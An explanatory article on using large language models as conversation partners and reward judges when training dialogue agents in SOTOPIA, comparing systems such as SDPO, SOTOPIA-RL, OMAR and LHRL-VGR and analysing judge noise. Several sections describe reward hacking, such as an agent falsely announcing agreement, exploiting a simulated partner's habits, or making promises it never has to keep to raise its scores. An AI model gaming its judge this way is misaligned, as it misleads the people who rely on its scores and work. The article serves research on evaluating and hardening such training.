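# Frontier Language Models as Conversation Partner and Reward Judge in Dialogue Training, and the Risks of Depending on One Judge

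## How one model can be both the conversation partner and the judge

A dialogue agent is a language model that holds a conversation to get something done, such as settling a price or talking a friend out of a bad plan. Researchers now often train these agents through practice conversations with a second language model, usually a stronger one. A language model then reads the transcript and scores how well the agent reached its goal, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's weights to make high-scoring conversations more likely. The same model can be both the conversation partner and the judge, in which case a reported improvement depends partly on that one model as well as on the agent. Most published experiments train small open models, with roughly four to eight billion parameters, on simulated social scenes, so they provide only indirect evidence about the largest systems.

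### Why practice needs a partner and a judge

A program can mark thousands of attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer or a programming task with tests, but a conversation usually has no answer key. An agent also cannot practise conversation alone, because each line it produces changes what the other speaker would say next, and a stored transcript holds only replies to somebody else's lines. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) add in *SOTOPIA-RL* that single lines are hard to mark, because a misleading claim in a negotiation may help to secure a better deal, whereas a wrong step in a proof usually spoils the result.

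Some conversations can be checked by a rule because they were designed to end in a testable result. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 180 everyday coordination scenarios, including one in which two neighbours split a $240 fence bill. After each conversation, each speaker independently fills in a form with the plan it believes the two agreed on, and a program tests whether the forms match and whether the plan respects both speakers' private limits. The paper also cites older tasks of this type, including negotiation games in which agents divide up items and customer-service tests in which the agent must leave a database in the correct state. Kang and colleagues still leave a fifth of the training reward to a model judge, which checks that the conversation supports the recorded plan.

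For everything else, the obvious judges are people, but they are slow. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) paid crowd workers $12.40 an hour to rate finished conversations in *SOTOPIA*, the simulated social environment that much of this research uses. One rating took 10 to 15 minutes, and only 43 of 235 candidates passed the vetting. At that pace, rating 10,000 training conversations once each would take about 1,700 to 2,500 hours and cost $21,000 to $31,000, not including the cost of paying people to hold the conversations. The delay is probably a bigger problem than the cost, because the algorithm needs the scores from one batch before it can improve the agent and generate the next.

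So researchers use models in both roles. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes simulated users as a prominent way to scale both training and evaluation. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) accept that AI judges scale better than human raters but argue that replacing the raters changes the training target, because the agent then learns to satisfy another model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots.

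### Four roles and their overlaps

The *trained agent*, also called the policy, is the model whose weights change. The *partner* plays the other speaker; when that speaker is a customer or someone asking an assistant for help, researchers call the partner a user simulator. The *training judge* supplies the training scores, which are used either directly as reward or to select conversations for the agent to imitate. The *final evaluator*, a model or a person, produces the score reported after training.

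The conversation partner appears in both training and the final test, and it may be a different model in each. The training judge sometimes works indirectly. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, annotate finished conversations, then trained a smaller reward model to reproduce the annotations. The smaller model does the scoring during training, based on what it learned from GPT-4o.

When the conversation partner is also the training judge, the same model writes half of the transcript and then grades it. If that model favors a certain style of bargaining, such as early compromise in warm language, the preference can affect the agent twice, through the partner's replies to that style and through the score.

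A different problem arises when the judge used in training also does the final evaluation. Because the agent has adjusted to that judge throughout training, a high final score may come from better conversation or from a closer fit to the judge's biases, and there is no way to tell which from the score alone.

The conversation partner can also serve as the final evaluator. This does not affect the training signal, but it makes the test depend on one model, which rates conversations it took part in. For example, *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the training judge and GPT-4o as both the test partner and the final evaluator, so the training judge had no role in the test.

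The agent being trained and its partner can also be the same model, as in *self-play*, where copies of one model take both sides of the conversation. Separate models may still be closely related. Kang and colleagues used different models as the partner, training judge and final evaluator, but all three came from Alibaba's Qwen family.

### The SOTOPIA environment

SOTOPIA first appeared in 2023 as a test of social skill. Each task has a scenario that both speakers know, two characters, and a private goal for each character. In one sample scenario, a seller is asking $100 for an antique chair. The buyer's goal is to get it for $80 and the seller's is to sell it for $90, and neither knows the other's target price. The environment has 90 scenarios and 40 characters, each with an occupation, a personality, values and a secret. Zhou and colleagues matched five pairs of characters to every scenario,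 which gives 450 tasks.

How much one character knows about the other depends on their relationship. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see everything in each other's profile except the secret. Acquaintances see a few public facts, and strangers see nothing. The characters take turns, and each time they may speak, gesture, perform a physical action, do nothing or leave. The episode ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns, a limit the researchers chose because people could normally finish within it.

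A judge then rates each character on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Scale | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behaviour was natural and fitted the character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether the character gained new and important information |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the character kept private matters private |
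| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship, or the character's standing, got better or worse |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of social norms or law |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Gains and losses, immediate or long-term |

Papers often report the plain average of the seven ratings as an overall score. Because two of the scales stop at zero and two at five, that average cannot exceed about 5.7, so an overall score of 3.7 is better than it looks. Training work usually tries to raise the *goal score*, which is the rating on the goal dimension. The judge's instructions for this rating are to restate the character's goal, analyse how far the character achieved it, and give a whole number from 0 to 10. Many papers also report results on a harder subset, SOTOPIA-hard. It began as the 20 tasks that were most difficult for GPT-4, and Yu and colleagues describe it as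 14 scenarios.

In the original study, GPT-4 was the automatic judge, and Zhou and colleagues compared its ratings with those of the paid raters. GPT-4 was also one of the four models that played the characters, and it had drafted the characters, relationships and scenarios, which the researchers then checked and corrected by hand. One model therefore had all three roles before anyone trained an agent in SOTOPIA. Zhou and colleagues built the environment for evaluation, but they suggested that future work could use the automatic scores as training rewards.

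### One episode, from first line to weight update

The SOTOPIA paper mentions sharing a blanket with a friend as a simple social goal. In an invented version that illustrates the whole process, Ada and Luis are camping in October with one blanket between them. The trained agent plays Ada, whose private goal is to keep the blanket all night. The partner plays Luis, whose private goal is to have it for at least part of the night.

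Ada first says she feels a cold coming on. Luis says he is freezing too and suggests they share. Ada offers him her spare jumper and the sheltered side of the tent if she can have the blanket. Luis takes the jumper but wants the blanket from three o'clock. Ada agrees, says good night and leaves the conversation.

The judge reads the transcript and gives Ada a goal score of 7 because she kept the blanket for most of the night. A stricter judge could defend a 4 from the same transcript, because her goal was to keep the blanket all night and she didn't.

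*Reinforcement learning* then uses the score to train the agent. The agent tries something, receives a number as a reward, and shifts towards whatever earned high numbers. A single score of 7 is not much use for this, because 7 may be a poor result in an easy scenario. The algorithm needs something to compare it with.

*Group-relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, gets the comparison from the agent itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method for mathematical reasoning. The agent produces several outputs from the same starting point, a judge or reward model scores each one, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread:

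$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of output $i$, $G$ is the size of the group, and $A_i$ is the output's *advantage*. If the agent plays the blanket scene four times and the judge gives 3, 5, 7 and 9, the average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the advantages are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Each advantage applies to every word of Ada's lines in its conversation. The update makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, as *COPO* (2025) summarizes GRPO. The method also limits how much a single update can gain by shifting probabilities, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the agent. In the simplest set-up, Luis's lines receive no update because the partner's weights stay fixed.

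The group can consist of whole conversations or of alternative replies at one point in a conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes earlier work of the first kind, in which an external judge gives each simulated conversation one reward. Wang and colleagues score individual replies instead, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. The judge gives a goal score before and after each reply, and the reward depends on the share of the remaining points the reply gained. If Ada's goal score is 4 before she offers the jumper and 7 afterwards, she has gained 3 of the 6 remaining points, and their formula gives a goal reward of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reply that lowered her score from 4 to 3 would receive 0.375.

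Under GRPO, a judge that scores every conversation in a group two points too high does no harm, provided the ceiling of 10 doesn't cap any scores, because the average also rises by two and the advantages stay the same. Uneven generosity within the group does change what the agent learns. Ties are a separate problem. *RePO* (2025) notes that when all outputs earn the same reward, the advantage is zero and the learning signal fades, which can easily happen with whole-number scores. Near-ties may be worse. With scores of 7, 7, 7 and 8, the last conversation has an advantage of about 1.73, more than the 9 earned in the widely spread group above, yet the one-point difference could be due only to the judge's inconsistency.

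Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SocialRL* that the group average is a poor comparison for dialogue, because at the same turn one conversation may be in the middle of a quarrel and another close to agreement. They prefer an older method, *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the eventual score from the current state of the conversation. The choice of method affects how noisy the learning is, but both methods still learn from whatever the judge rewards.

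### What the training maximizes

Training aims at the highest average judge score over the conversations that agent and partner produce together. In symbols:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi_\theta,\, \mu)}\big[\, f(\tau, g) \,\big]$$

The agent is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$; the partner is $\mu$; $\tau$ is a finished conversation; $g$ is the agent's private goal; $f$ is the judge; and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over scenarios and over the chance involved in generating text. How likely a particular conversation is depends on both speakers:

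$$p(\tau) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, g)\;\mu(b_t \mid h_t, a_t, g')$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's line at turn $t$, $b_t$ the partner's answer, $h_t$ the conversation so far and $g'$ the partner's own goal. Training can change only $\pi_\theta$. The researchers choose $\mu$ and $f$, and both choices are inside the number. The partner is easy to overlook, because papers often leave it out of the notation. Wang and colleagues, in *SocialRL*, write the average as if it depended on the agent alone, with the partner's reply tucked into the rule that moves the conversation from one state to the next.

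A made-up example shows how much the choice of partner and judge can matter. Suppose Ada gets the blanket for the whole night in eight conversations out of ten when the model playing Luis gives way easily, but in only three out of ten when a more stubborn model plays him. In the rest, she gets it for half the night. Every judge gives 10 for the whole night, but a strict judge gives 5 for half the night and a lenient judge gives 7. With the same weights, Ada's average goal score is 9.4 with the yielding partner and the lenient judge, and 6.5 with the stubborn partner and the strict judge.

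The final test has the same form, except that the agent's weights no longer change, a test partner replaces $\mu$, and a final evaluator replaces $f$. A trained agent's published goal score therefore depends on up to four models besides the agent: the training partner, the training judge, the test partner, and the final evaluator.

### Reward hacking, overoptimization and judge dependence

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. For example, Ada might learn to end every conversation by announcing that the matter is settled and the blanket is hers. If the judge takes this for an agreement when Luis has said neither yes nor no, her score goes up even though she hasn't got the blanket. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives a similar definition, in which the policy improves a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts in it.

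Formal definitions of reward hacking are stricter, and they differ over how bad the outcome must be. They all compare a *proxy reward*, the score that training uses, with a *true reward*, the thing the designers care about. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal account in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy "unhackable" only if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, a condition that very few proxies meet. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy trained on the proxy as reward hacking when its true reward falls below that of the policy it started from. Suppose a judge's average score for an agent rises from 6 to 9 while human raters keep giving it 5. This is reward hacking in the broad sense but not under *Correlated Proxies*, which would require the human rating to drop below 5. The broad sense suits dialogue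 training better, since a paper can still report a large gain for an agent that has stopped improving.

*Overoptimization* means continuing to train after increases in the proxy reward have stopped raising the true score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the word for optimizing so hard against a learned scorer that the true objective eventually suffers, and connects it with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it as the regime in which more proxy reward strictly means less true reward. Detecting overoptimization requires a second score to compare with the proxy. In dialogue, the closest thing to a true score is usually the verdict of human raters. Because human labels are expensive, Gao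 and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of people and called its output the "gold" reward.

*Judge dependence* is the extent to which a training result holds only under the model that scored it. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), which trains the simulated user rather than the assistant, lists this kind of dependence among its limitations. The reward comes from one powerful judge, and the trained model may learn to exploit that judge's blind spots.

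Yu and colleagues treat judge dependence as a form of reward hacking, a term they apply to gains that are confined to one partner model, are tied to one evaluator, or fail to carry over to people. That works as a checklist, but judge dependence and reward hacking can each occur without the other. Two competent judges may disagree on whether most of a night counts as success, and an agent trained under the lenient one will look worse under the strict one without having exploited anything. Two judges may also share a blind spot. If both accept Ada's announcement as an agreement, her gain is still reward hacking even though it persists when the evaluator changes.

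An agent can also exploit its conversation partner. According to *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, simulated users often show artifacts such as agreeing with the model's errors, and an agent can learn to win the simulator's approval instead of succeeding at the task. In the tent example, Luis might hand over the blanket whenever Ada apologizes first. A score of 10 for Ada would then be correct given the transcript, so exposing the problem would require changing Luis rather than the judge.

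## Which models fill which role in published training systems

Goal scores in this literature are less comparable than they look. Almost all of them come from SOTOPIA, but each research team picks its own conversation partner and judges. Five systems published between 2024 and 2026 show how much these choices vary.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dialogue Action Tokens*, steered an unchanged language model with a small add-on network. Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, trained an agent on matched pairs of better and worse stretches of conversation. Yu and colleagues built SOTOPIA-RL around a small reward model. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, had a single model play every speaker, an approach they call OMAR. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on hierarchical reasoning, presented LHRL-VGR, short for "linearized hierarchical reinforcement learning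 with variance-gated rewards".

These systems add a fifth role to the four described earlier. A *demonstrator* is a model whose conversations the agent imitates before reward training begins. This step, called behaviour cloning, teaches a small model to converse fluently and in the required format, which gives reward training a usable starting point.

| System | Base model | Demonstrator | Partner in training | Training judge | Partner at test | Final evaluator |
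|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue Action Tokens | Llama-2-7B-chat, weights frozen | The model itself | Llama-2-7B-chat | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-7B-chat; Llama-3-8B-instruct | GPT-4 |
| SDPO | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4-turbo | The agent itself; GPT-4o | GPT-4o | The agent itself; GPT-4o; GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| SOTOPIA-RL | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | None live; self-play dialogues cut into single turns | Qwen2.5-7B reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels | GPT-4o; an imitation-trained agent | GPT-4o |
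| OMAR | Qwen2.5-7B | Example dialogues | Copies of the agent | GPT-5 | Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-Chat |
| LHRL-VGR | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | None live; dialogues from the imitation-trained agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |

An OpenAI model gives the final score in every row. If SOTOPIA-RL's reward model counts as an OpenAI judge because it was trained on GPT-4o's output, only LHRL-VGR uses a training judge and a final evaluator from different companies.

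Two of the systems, SOTOPIA-RL and LHRL-VGR, have no live partner during reinforcement learning. The agent receives a stored conversation up to some point and writes several alternatives for its next line, which the judge scores without a reply from the partner. The partner's habits can still influence the agent through the earlier lines. This takes much less compute than playing out every alternative to the end, but the judge has to estimate how the conversation would have continued.

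OpenAI's GPT-4 also wrote the training tasks. SOTOPIA-π, a 2024 follow-up to SOTOPIA, used it to generate scenarios that do not overlap with the test set, and SDPO, SOTOPIA-RL and LHRL-VGR all train on them. SOTOPIA-π was also a training method. According to Yu and colleagues, the agent first imitates a stronger model and then learns from its own conversations after they are rated.

Three of the five papers have company authors, from Alibaba for SDPO and LHRL-VGR and from Microsoft for OMAR. All five agents are experimental, so the table describes published research and is not a guide to how companies train their commercial assistants.

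### A cheap judge and a judge that edits

Li and colleagues left Llama-2-7B-chat unchanged to avoid a known failure of reward training, in which the agent's language drifts away from human language until it becomes unreadable. Instead, they trained a small network that takes the model's internal summary of the conversation and produces 64 numbers, which a fixed matrix expands into two artificial tokens. The system places these tokens before the conversation to influence the next line. The small network first learns to reproduce the model's normal behaviour, and reinforcement learning then changes only that network.

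GPT-4 gave the final scores, but GPT-3.5 supplied the training rewards because it was cheaper to use for scoring 10,000 practice conversations. With an unsteered copy of Llama-2 as the partner, steering raised the model's average across the seven SOTOPIA ratings from 3.24 to 3.59. GPT-4 scored 3.53 in the steered model's place. The reported uncertainty on each figure is about 0.13 or 0.14, so the gain over the unsteered model is fairly convincing, but the lead over GPT-4 is not.

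In SDPO, the judge also selects which parts of a conversation to train on. Kong and colleagues built on *direct preference optimization*, which uses pairs of texts instead of numerical rewards and makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one. Their agent talked to itself and to GPT-4o. When a conversation had a goal score below 7, GPT-4o identified the turn where it went wrong. The agent replayed the conversation five times from just before that turn, and the researchers kept the replay with the best goal score, using the relationship score to break ties. If that replay beat the original, GPT-4o selected the stretch responsible for the improvement as the preferred text, and a stretch of equal length from the failed conversation served as the rejected text.

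In one published example, a woman tries to persuade an acquaintance to go camping for a weekend. In the failed version, she settles for a city hotel and gets a goal score of 2. In the repaired version, she accepts a day in the park but secures a trial night of camping, and her score rises to 6. GPT-4o scored the conversation, located the mistake and chose the lesson, so its view of what counts as progress influenced all three steps. With GPT-4o as the test partner, the finished agent scored 8.13, compared with 7.90 for GPT-4o itself.

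### Planning each line before writing it

Wang and colleagues worried that an agent trained on goal scores might find "shortcut utterances" that raise the score without social reasoning. They also objected to giving every line the same kind of reward, since a greeting and a counter-offer serve different purposes. LHRL-VGR therefore splits each turn into two steps. The model first reasons about the situation and writes a strategy of 20 to 50 words covering what to say, the tone and the goal. The same model then writes the line from the strategy, without access to the reasoning behind it.

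In one example, a man named Finnegan wants to support a colleague, Sophia, while keeping the relationship professional. His strategy is to praise her efforts, promise to do small tasks such as sending reminders, and reassure her without overcommitting. In his next line, he offers to follow up on the meeting reminder and review her draft midweek.

The researchers first trained the agent to imitate GPT-4o, which produced strategies and replies for 100 scenarios, each with five pairs of characters. For this training, they kept the two conversations per scenario in which each side had scored best. The trained agent then generated conversations from another 310 scenarios, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated every turn. As starting points for reinforcement learning, the researchers chose the early turns where the agent had not yet achieved its goal and a few later turns from each conversation, including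 one where it had already succeeded and only had to maintain that result.

At each starting point, the agent writes eight strategies. Claude predicts how the rest of the conversation would go under each one and gives up to 5 points for the outcome, deducting points for side effects such as a leaked secret or a damaged friendship. A strategy earns up to 2 more points for containing both an instruction and an aim. The agent also writes one reply per strategy, and the strategy's reward combines its own rating with the progress that reply makes. The best-performing setting weighted the rating at 40 percent and the progress at 60 percent.

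Since no partner answers at this stage, Claude has to imagine how both speakers would behave to make the forecast. It therefore acts as a simulated partner as well as a judge, and the agent learns to do well against that imagined partner. When the researchers removed the reward components one at a time, removing the forecast lowered the goal score from 7.63 to 7.20, about as much as removing the goal reward for replies, which lowered it to 7.21.

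### From Claude's scores to a reward

The agent next takes its highest-rated strategy and writes eight replies to it. The goal reward described earlier depends on how far a reply moves Claude's goal score, here from $s$ to $s'$. Written out in full, it is

$$r = \frac{1 + \hat g}{2}, \qquad \hat g = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s'-s}{10-s} & \text{if } s' \ge s \\[2ex] \dfrac{s'-s}{s} & \text{if } s' < s \end{cases}$$

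A rise from 6 to 8 earns 0.75, and no change earns 0.5. The formula measures a fall as a fraction of the starting score, so a drop from 8 to 6 loses two of eight points and earns 0.375.

The formula comes from AMPO, an earlier method that trains an agent to choose among ways of thinking before it replies. Wang and colleagues adopted it to keep training stable, but it also affects how much the reward favors risk. Suppose Ada, the camper from the earlier example, has a goal score of 8. A safe reply keeps her there and earns 0.5. A bold reply is equally likely to raise her score to 9, which earns 0.75, or lower it to 6, which earns 0.375. The bold reply earns about 0.56 on average, so the formula alone favors it, even though it lowers her expected score by half a point. Near the bottom of the scale, the formula favors caution instead.

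The "variance gate" in the system's name deals with unreliable scoring. Claude can give slightly different goal scores to nearly identical conversations, so a small difference between two replies may mean nothing. The system calculates the variance of the goal scores in each group of eight replies and applies the goal reward if the variance exceeds 0.3. Otherwise, Claude compares the replies on how well each one carries out the strategy, and that rating becomes the reward. A simple rule then lowers the reward of any reply that repeats word pairs from the agent's previous line.

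The earlier near-tie, with scores of 7, 7, 7 and 8, has a variance of about 0.19, so the gate would send that group to the strategy comparison. Scores of 3, 5, 7 and 9 have a variance of 5, so the gate would keep the goal reward. The two rewards use different scales, but this is harmless because the gate picks one reward for the whole group and GRPO rescales rewards within each group.

Two alternatives to the gate scored lower. When GPT-4o labelled each turn in advance as goal-directed or social, the final goal score was 8.35, compared with 8.78 with the gate. When the agent labelled its own turns, it soon labelled them all social and finished at 8.10, lower than its score after imitation alone. The gate therefore seems to be a useful defence against noise, but it does not protect against a consistent bias in Claude, because Claude answers both questions.

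Wang and colleagues used a judge different from their base model, Qwen2.5-7B, "to prevent reward hacking and reduce training bias". This guards against a judge that scores writing from its own model family too highly. It also keeps the reinforcement learning from optimizing against GPT-4o's scores, though they do not give this as a reason. GPT-4o still influences the agent through the demonstrations.

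### Where the gain in LHRL-VGR comes from

The scores below all have GPT-4o as both partner and evaluator.

| Agent | Goal score, all tasks | Goal score, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.19 | 6.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 6.71 | 5.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to plan first | 6.74 | 5.91 |
| After imitating GPT-4o | 8.27 | 7.11 |
| After imitation and training on the goal reward alone | 8.56 | 7.23 |
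| After imitation and the full LHRL-VGR training | 8.78 | 7.65 |

The trained agent beats GPT-4o by 0.59 points on the full set and 0.68 on the hard tasks. The relative gain on the full set is 7.2 percent, compared with 7.32 percent in the paper's abstract.

Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning, when the agent learned to imitate GPT-4o, the model that would later be its conversation partner and judge. Compared with the model that had planning but no training, the goal score on the full set rose by 2.04 points, of which imitation contributed 1.53, or three quarters. On the hard tasks, imitation contributed 69 percent of the gain. If GPT-4o is too generous to conversation that resembles its own, the agent would have gained that advantage during the imitation stage.

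Imitation doesn't always raise the score from a GPT evaluator, though. In SDPO, imitating GPT-4-turbo lowered the Llama agent's score with GPT-4o as partner from 7.70 to 7.53. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the agent becoming easier to persuade. This may differ from the Qwen result partly because the untrained Llama already scored a point higher than the untrained Qwen, but the two teams' set-ups also differ in other ways.

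AMPO comes closest to LHRL-VGR in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, scoring 8.60 on the full set and 7.50 on the hard tasks. Yu and colleagues consider AMPO an unfair comparison for their agent because AMPO uses more than 640 tokens per line on average, many of them for reasoning. LHRL-VGR also generates reasoning before each line, so part of its lead over SOTOPIA-RL, which scores 8.31 and 7.17, may come from extra reasoning at test time rather than better rewards.

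The two papers also report identical scores for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four earlier training methods. These scores probably come from one set of measurements, so finding the same ranking in both papers shouldn't count as a replication.

### Sharing out credit in SOTOPIA-RL

LHRL-VGR judges a line by how far it seems to move the conversation at that moment. Yu and colleagues think this is the wrong time to ask, since the value of a line may show only later. In SOTOPIA-RL, GPT-4o reads the finished conversation and rates how much each of the agent's lines contributed to the result. The line's reward is

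$$r_t = G \cdot A_t$$

where $G$ is the goal score for the whole conversation and $A_t$, between 0 and 1, is the credit due to line $t$. Suppose Ada's conversation earned a 7. If GPT-4o gives full credit to her offer of the jumper, a third to her remark about a cold and none to her good night, the three lines earn 7, about 2.3 and 0. A clever line in a conversation that failed still earns something, but not much.

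The researchers compared several rules for dividing credit among an agent's lines, testing them on the hard tasks with an imitation-trained agent as partner. Imitation alone scored 6.76. Giving every line the full episode score lowered the result to 5.61, dividing the score into shares that sum to the total gave 6.74, and giving it all to one decisive line gave 6.64. Only crediting each line independently, without requiring the credits to add up to one, produced a clear gain, to 7.21.

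The score rose further, to 7.81, when GPT-4o rated each line's contribution to the relationship and to the agent's knowledge as well as to the goal, and the reward became the average of the three ratings after rescaling. The agent got better at reaching its goal even though only a third of the reward concerned the goal. Yu and colleagues suggest that the other two ratings help the conversation flow and make the combined reward harder to overfit.

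GPT-4o labels each line knowing how the conversation ended. That information isn't available while the agent is choosing its next line, so the smaller reward model, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, learns to predict the label from the conversation so far. When GPT-4o labelled each line without seeing what followed, the trained agent scored 6.69, slightly worse than after imitation.

Other models' labels had correlations above 0.7 with GPT-4o's, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't need a top model as labeller. That is plausible for the labels, but agents trained on different models' labels might still turn out differently, because training can amplify small but consistent differences between judges.

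SOTOPIA-RL's agent outscores GPT-4o on the hard tasks, 7.17 to 6.97, but this doesn't settle whether the training does more than copy GPT-4o. SOTOPIA-RL also argues that it does, because a copy could at best equal the original. However, LHRL-VGR reports that an agent that had only imitated GPT-4o scored 7.11 on the hard tasks with the same partner and evaluator. That agent learned from GPT-4o's best conversations, and a copy of those can easily beat GPT-4o's average. SOTOPIA-RL may still teach something new, and it also reports tests with other partners and evaluators.

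### A judge that writes its own criteria

SocialRL, by a different team (Wang and colleagues), gives the judge more freedom. After every line, a reward model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six qualities, including progress towards the goal, attention to the relationship and consistency with the character. It then checks the line against those criteria and scores each quality by the share met. If Ada's line meets three of four criteria for goal progress, it scores 0.75 for that quality.

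The same reward model classifies the conversation as early, middle or late stage and proposes a weight for each quality. Rapport and coherence get more weight early on, and the goal gets more in the middle. Fixed rules then cap and adjust the proposed weights. The reward for each line is the weighted total multiplied by 0.3, and the last line also receives a reward for the final outcome at full weight.

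Yes-or-no criteria are steadier than a bare score from 0 to 10, and a researcher can read them to see why a line scored badly. But a model that writes the criteria, applies them and proposes their weights has more ways to pass on its own preferences than one that only applies fixed criteria. The agent's test partners ranged from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-5.5, a more varied set than in most of this work.

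### One model for every speaker

In OMAR, Jiang and colleagues used a single Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and its conversation partners, giving it a separate character description for each participant. For training, they cut about 3,200 SOTOPIA conversations to the first two rounds or fewer and had the model continue each one. In each round, all participants speak at the same time, and they read one another's lines before the next round.

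GPT-5 reads the finished conversation and rates each speaker on the seven SOTOPIA dimensions, and the combined rating is that speaker's reward. Both speakers' lines update the same weights. The researchers used PPO rather than GRPO because GRPO compares independent attempts at the same task, and a buyer and seller negotiating over a car are not making independent attempts. They passed the final reward back in two steps, first to each turn and then to the words within it. GPT-5 also checks each line for faults such as repeated instructions or a mixture of languages, and a line that fails gets no turn-level reward even if the conversation ended well.

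Progress is hard to measure in self-play because the opponent improves too, so a better buyer faces a better seller. Jiang and colleagues therefore had the trained model hold 100 conversations with the untrained one, and compared its ratings with those the SOTOPIA-RL agent earned against the same opponent. OMAR scored moderately higher on the ratings used in training, and its lead was larger on five that were not part of the reward, such as empathy and willingness to compromise.

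The OMAR paper names GPT-5-Chat as the judge for "all evaluations" and GPT-5 as the source of the training reward. Some version of GPT-5 therefore appears to have done both jobs, which biases the comparison. OMAR's agent had trained on GPT-5's ratings, while its rival had trained on labels from GPT-4o, so some of the gap may come from OMAR's agent having learned what GPT-5 rates highly. The five new ratings test whether the agent improved on questions it hadn't trained on, but not whether a different judge would agree.

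In one of the paper's examples, a character who wants fried chicken tonight persuades a health-conscious friend by promising a trip to a salad bar tomorrow. Jiang and colleagues present this as strategic commitment, and between real friends it might be. But the simulated conversation ends before tomorrow, so the agent never has to keep the promise, which can still raise its scores for both the goal and the relationship.

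The same paper includes an experiment whose main reward does not depend on a judge. It uses Werewolf, a party game in which a few hidden werewolves try to outlast the villagers and the rules determine who wins. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to play all the parts. The reward was 1 for the winning side and 0 for the losers, reduced for players eliminated early. GPT-5 still screened individual lines for quality. When the trained model played the werewolves, their win rate rose from about 55 to 72 percent.

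## Re-scoring finished dialogues: noise, self-preference and change of judge

Unlike Werewolf, SOTOPIA has no result apart from the judge's score. A simple way to test a judge is to re-score a finished conversation after changing something that shouldn't affect the score, such as a comma, or after replacing the judge. This takes little work because nobody has to train an agent or generate new conversations. The partner's lines stay the same, so the partner can't explain a change in the score.

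### Noise in the goal score

Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the training judge for LHRL-VGR. They sampled 50 SOTOPIA dialogues and made eight copies of each with trivial edits, such as an added space, different punctuation or one substituted word. Claude gave each copy a goal score, and the researchers calculated the variance of the eight scores. For comparison, GPT-4o wrote eight different replies for the final turn of each dialogue, and Claude scored those too.

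| Variance of the eight goal scores | Trivially edited copies | Different final replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 44.4% | 32.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0% | 11.1% |
| Above 1 | 0% | 23.5% |

Claude responds to large differences between replies, since almost a quarter of those sets had a variance above 1. But in about two thirds of them, the variance was small enough for trivial edits to explain. The noise is also larger than the variances suggest. If Claude gave whole numbers, eight scores within one point of each other could not have a variance above 0.3, so in a third of the sets of near-identical conversations, Claude must have given scores at least two points apart. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain, because the published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of dialogues out of 50.

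LHRL-VGR uses the goal reward when the variance exceeds 0.3, so at least a third of the trivially edited sets would have passed as real differences in quality. A threshold of 0.6 would have excluded them all, along with 65 percent of the sets with different replies. When Wang and colleagues tried higher thresholds, the agent's final goal score fell steadily, so the 0.3 setting is a compromise that lets some noise through.

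GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation amplifies small errors, as in the earlier near-tie. Suppose each score is the reply's true quality plus an independent random error, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. The share of the variation in the advantages that reflects quality is then

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

With a noise variance of 0.3, quality accounts for 94 percent of the variation in scores when the total variance is 5, but only 25 percent when the total is 0.4. When all the replies are equally good, quality accounts for none of it, yet dividing by the group's standard deviation still scales the errors up to the usual size, so the agent's update is as large as one from an informative group. These updates point in different directions and mostly cancel over many groups, so the main harm is slower learning.

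Judge noise matters less in the final test because the test averages scores over many conversations, about 900 for LHRL-VGR on the full task set. Even with a noise variance of 0.6, judge noise would typically move that average by less than 0.03 points, while LHRL-VGR leads AMPO by 0.18.

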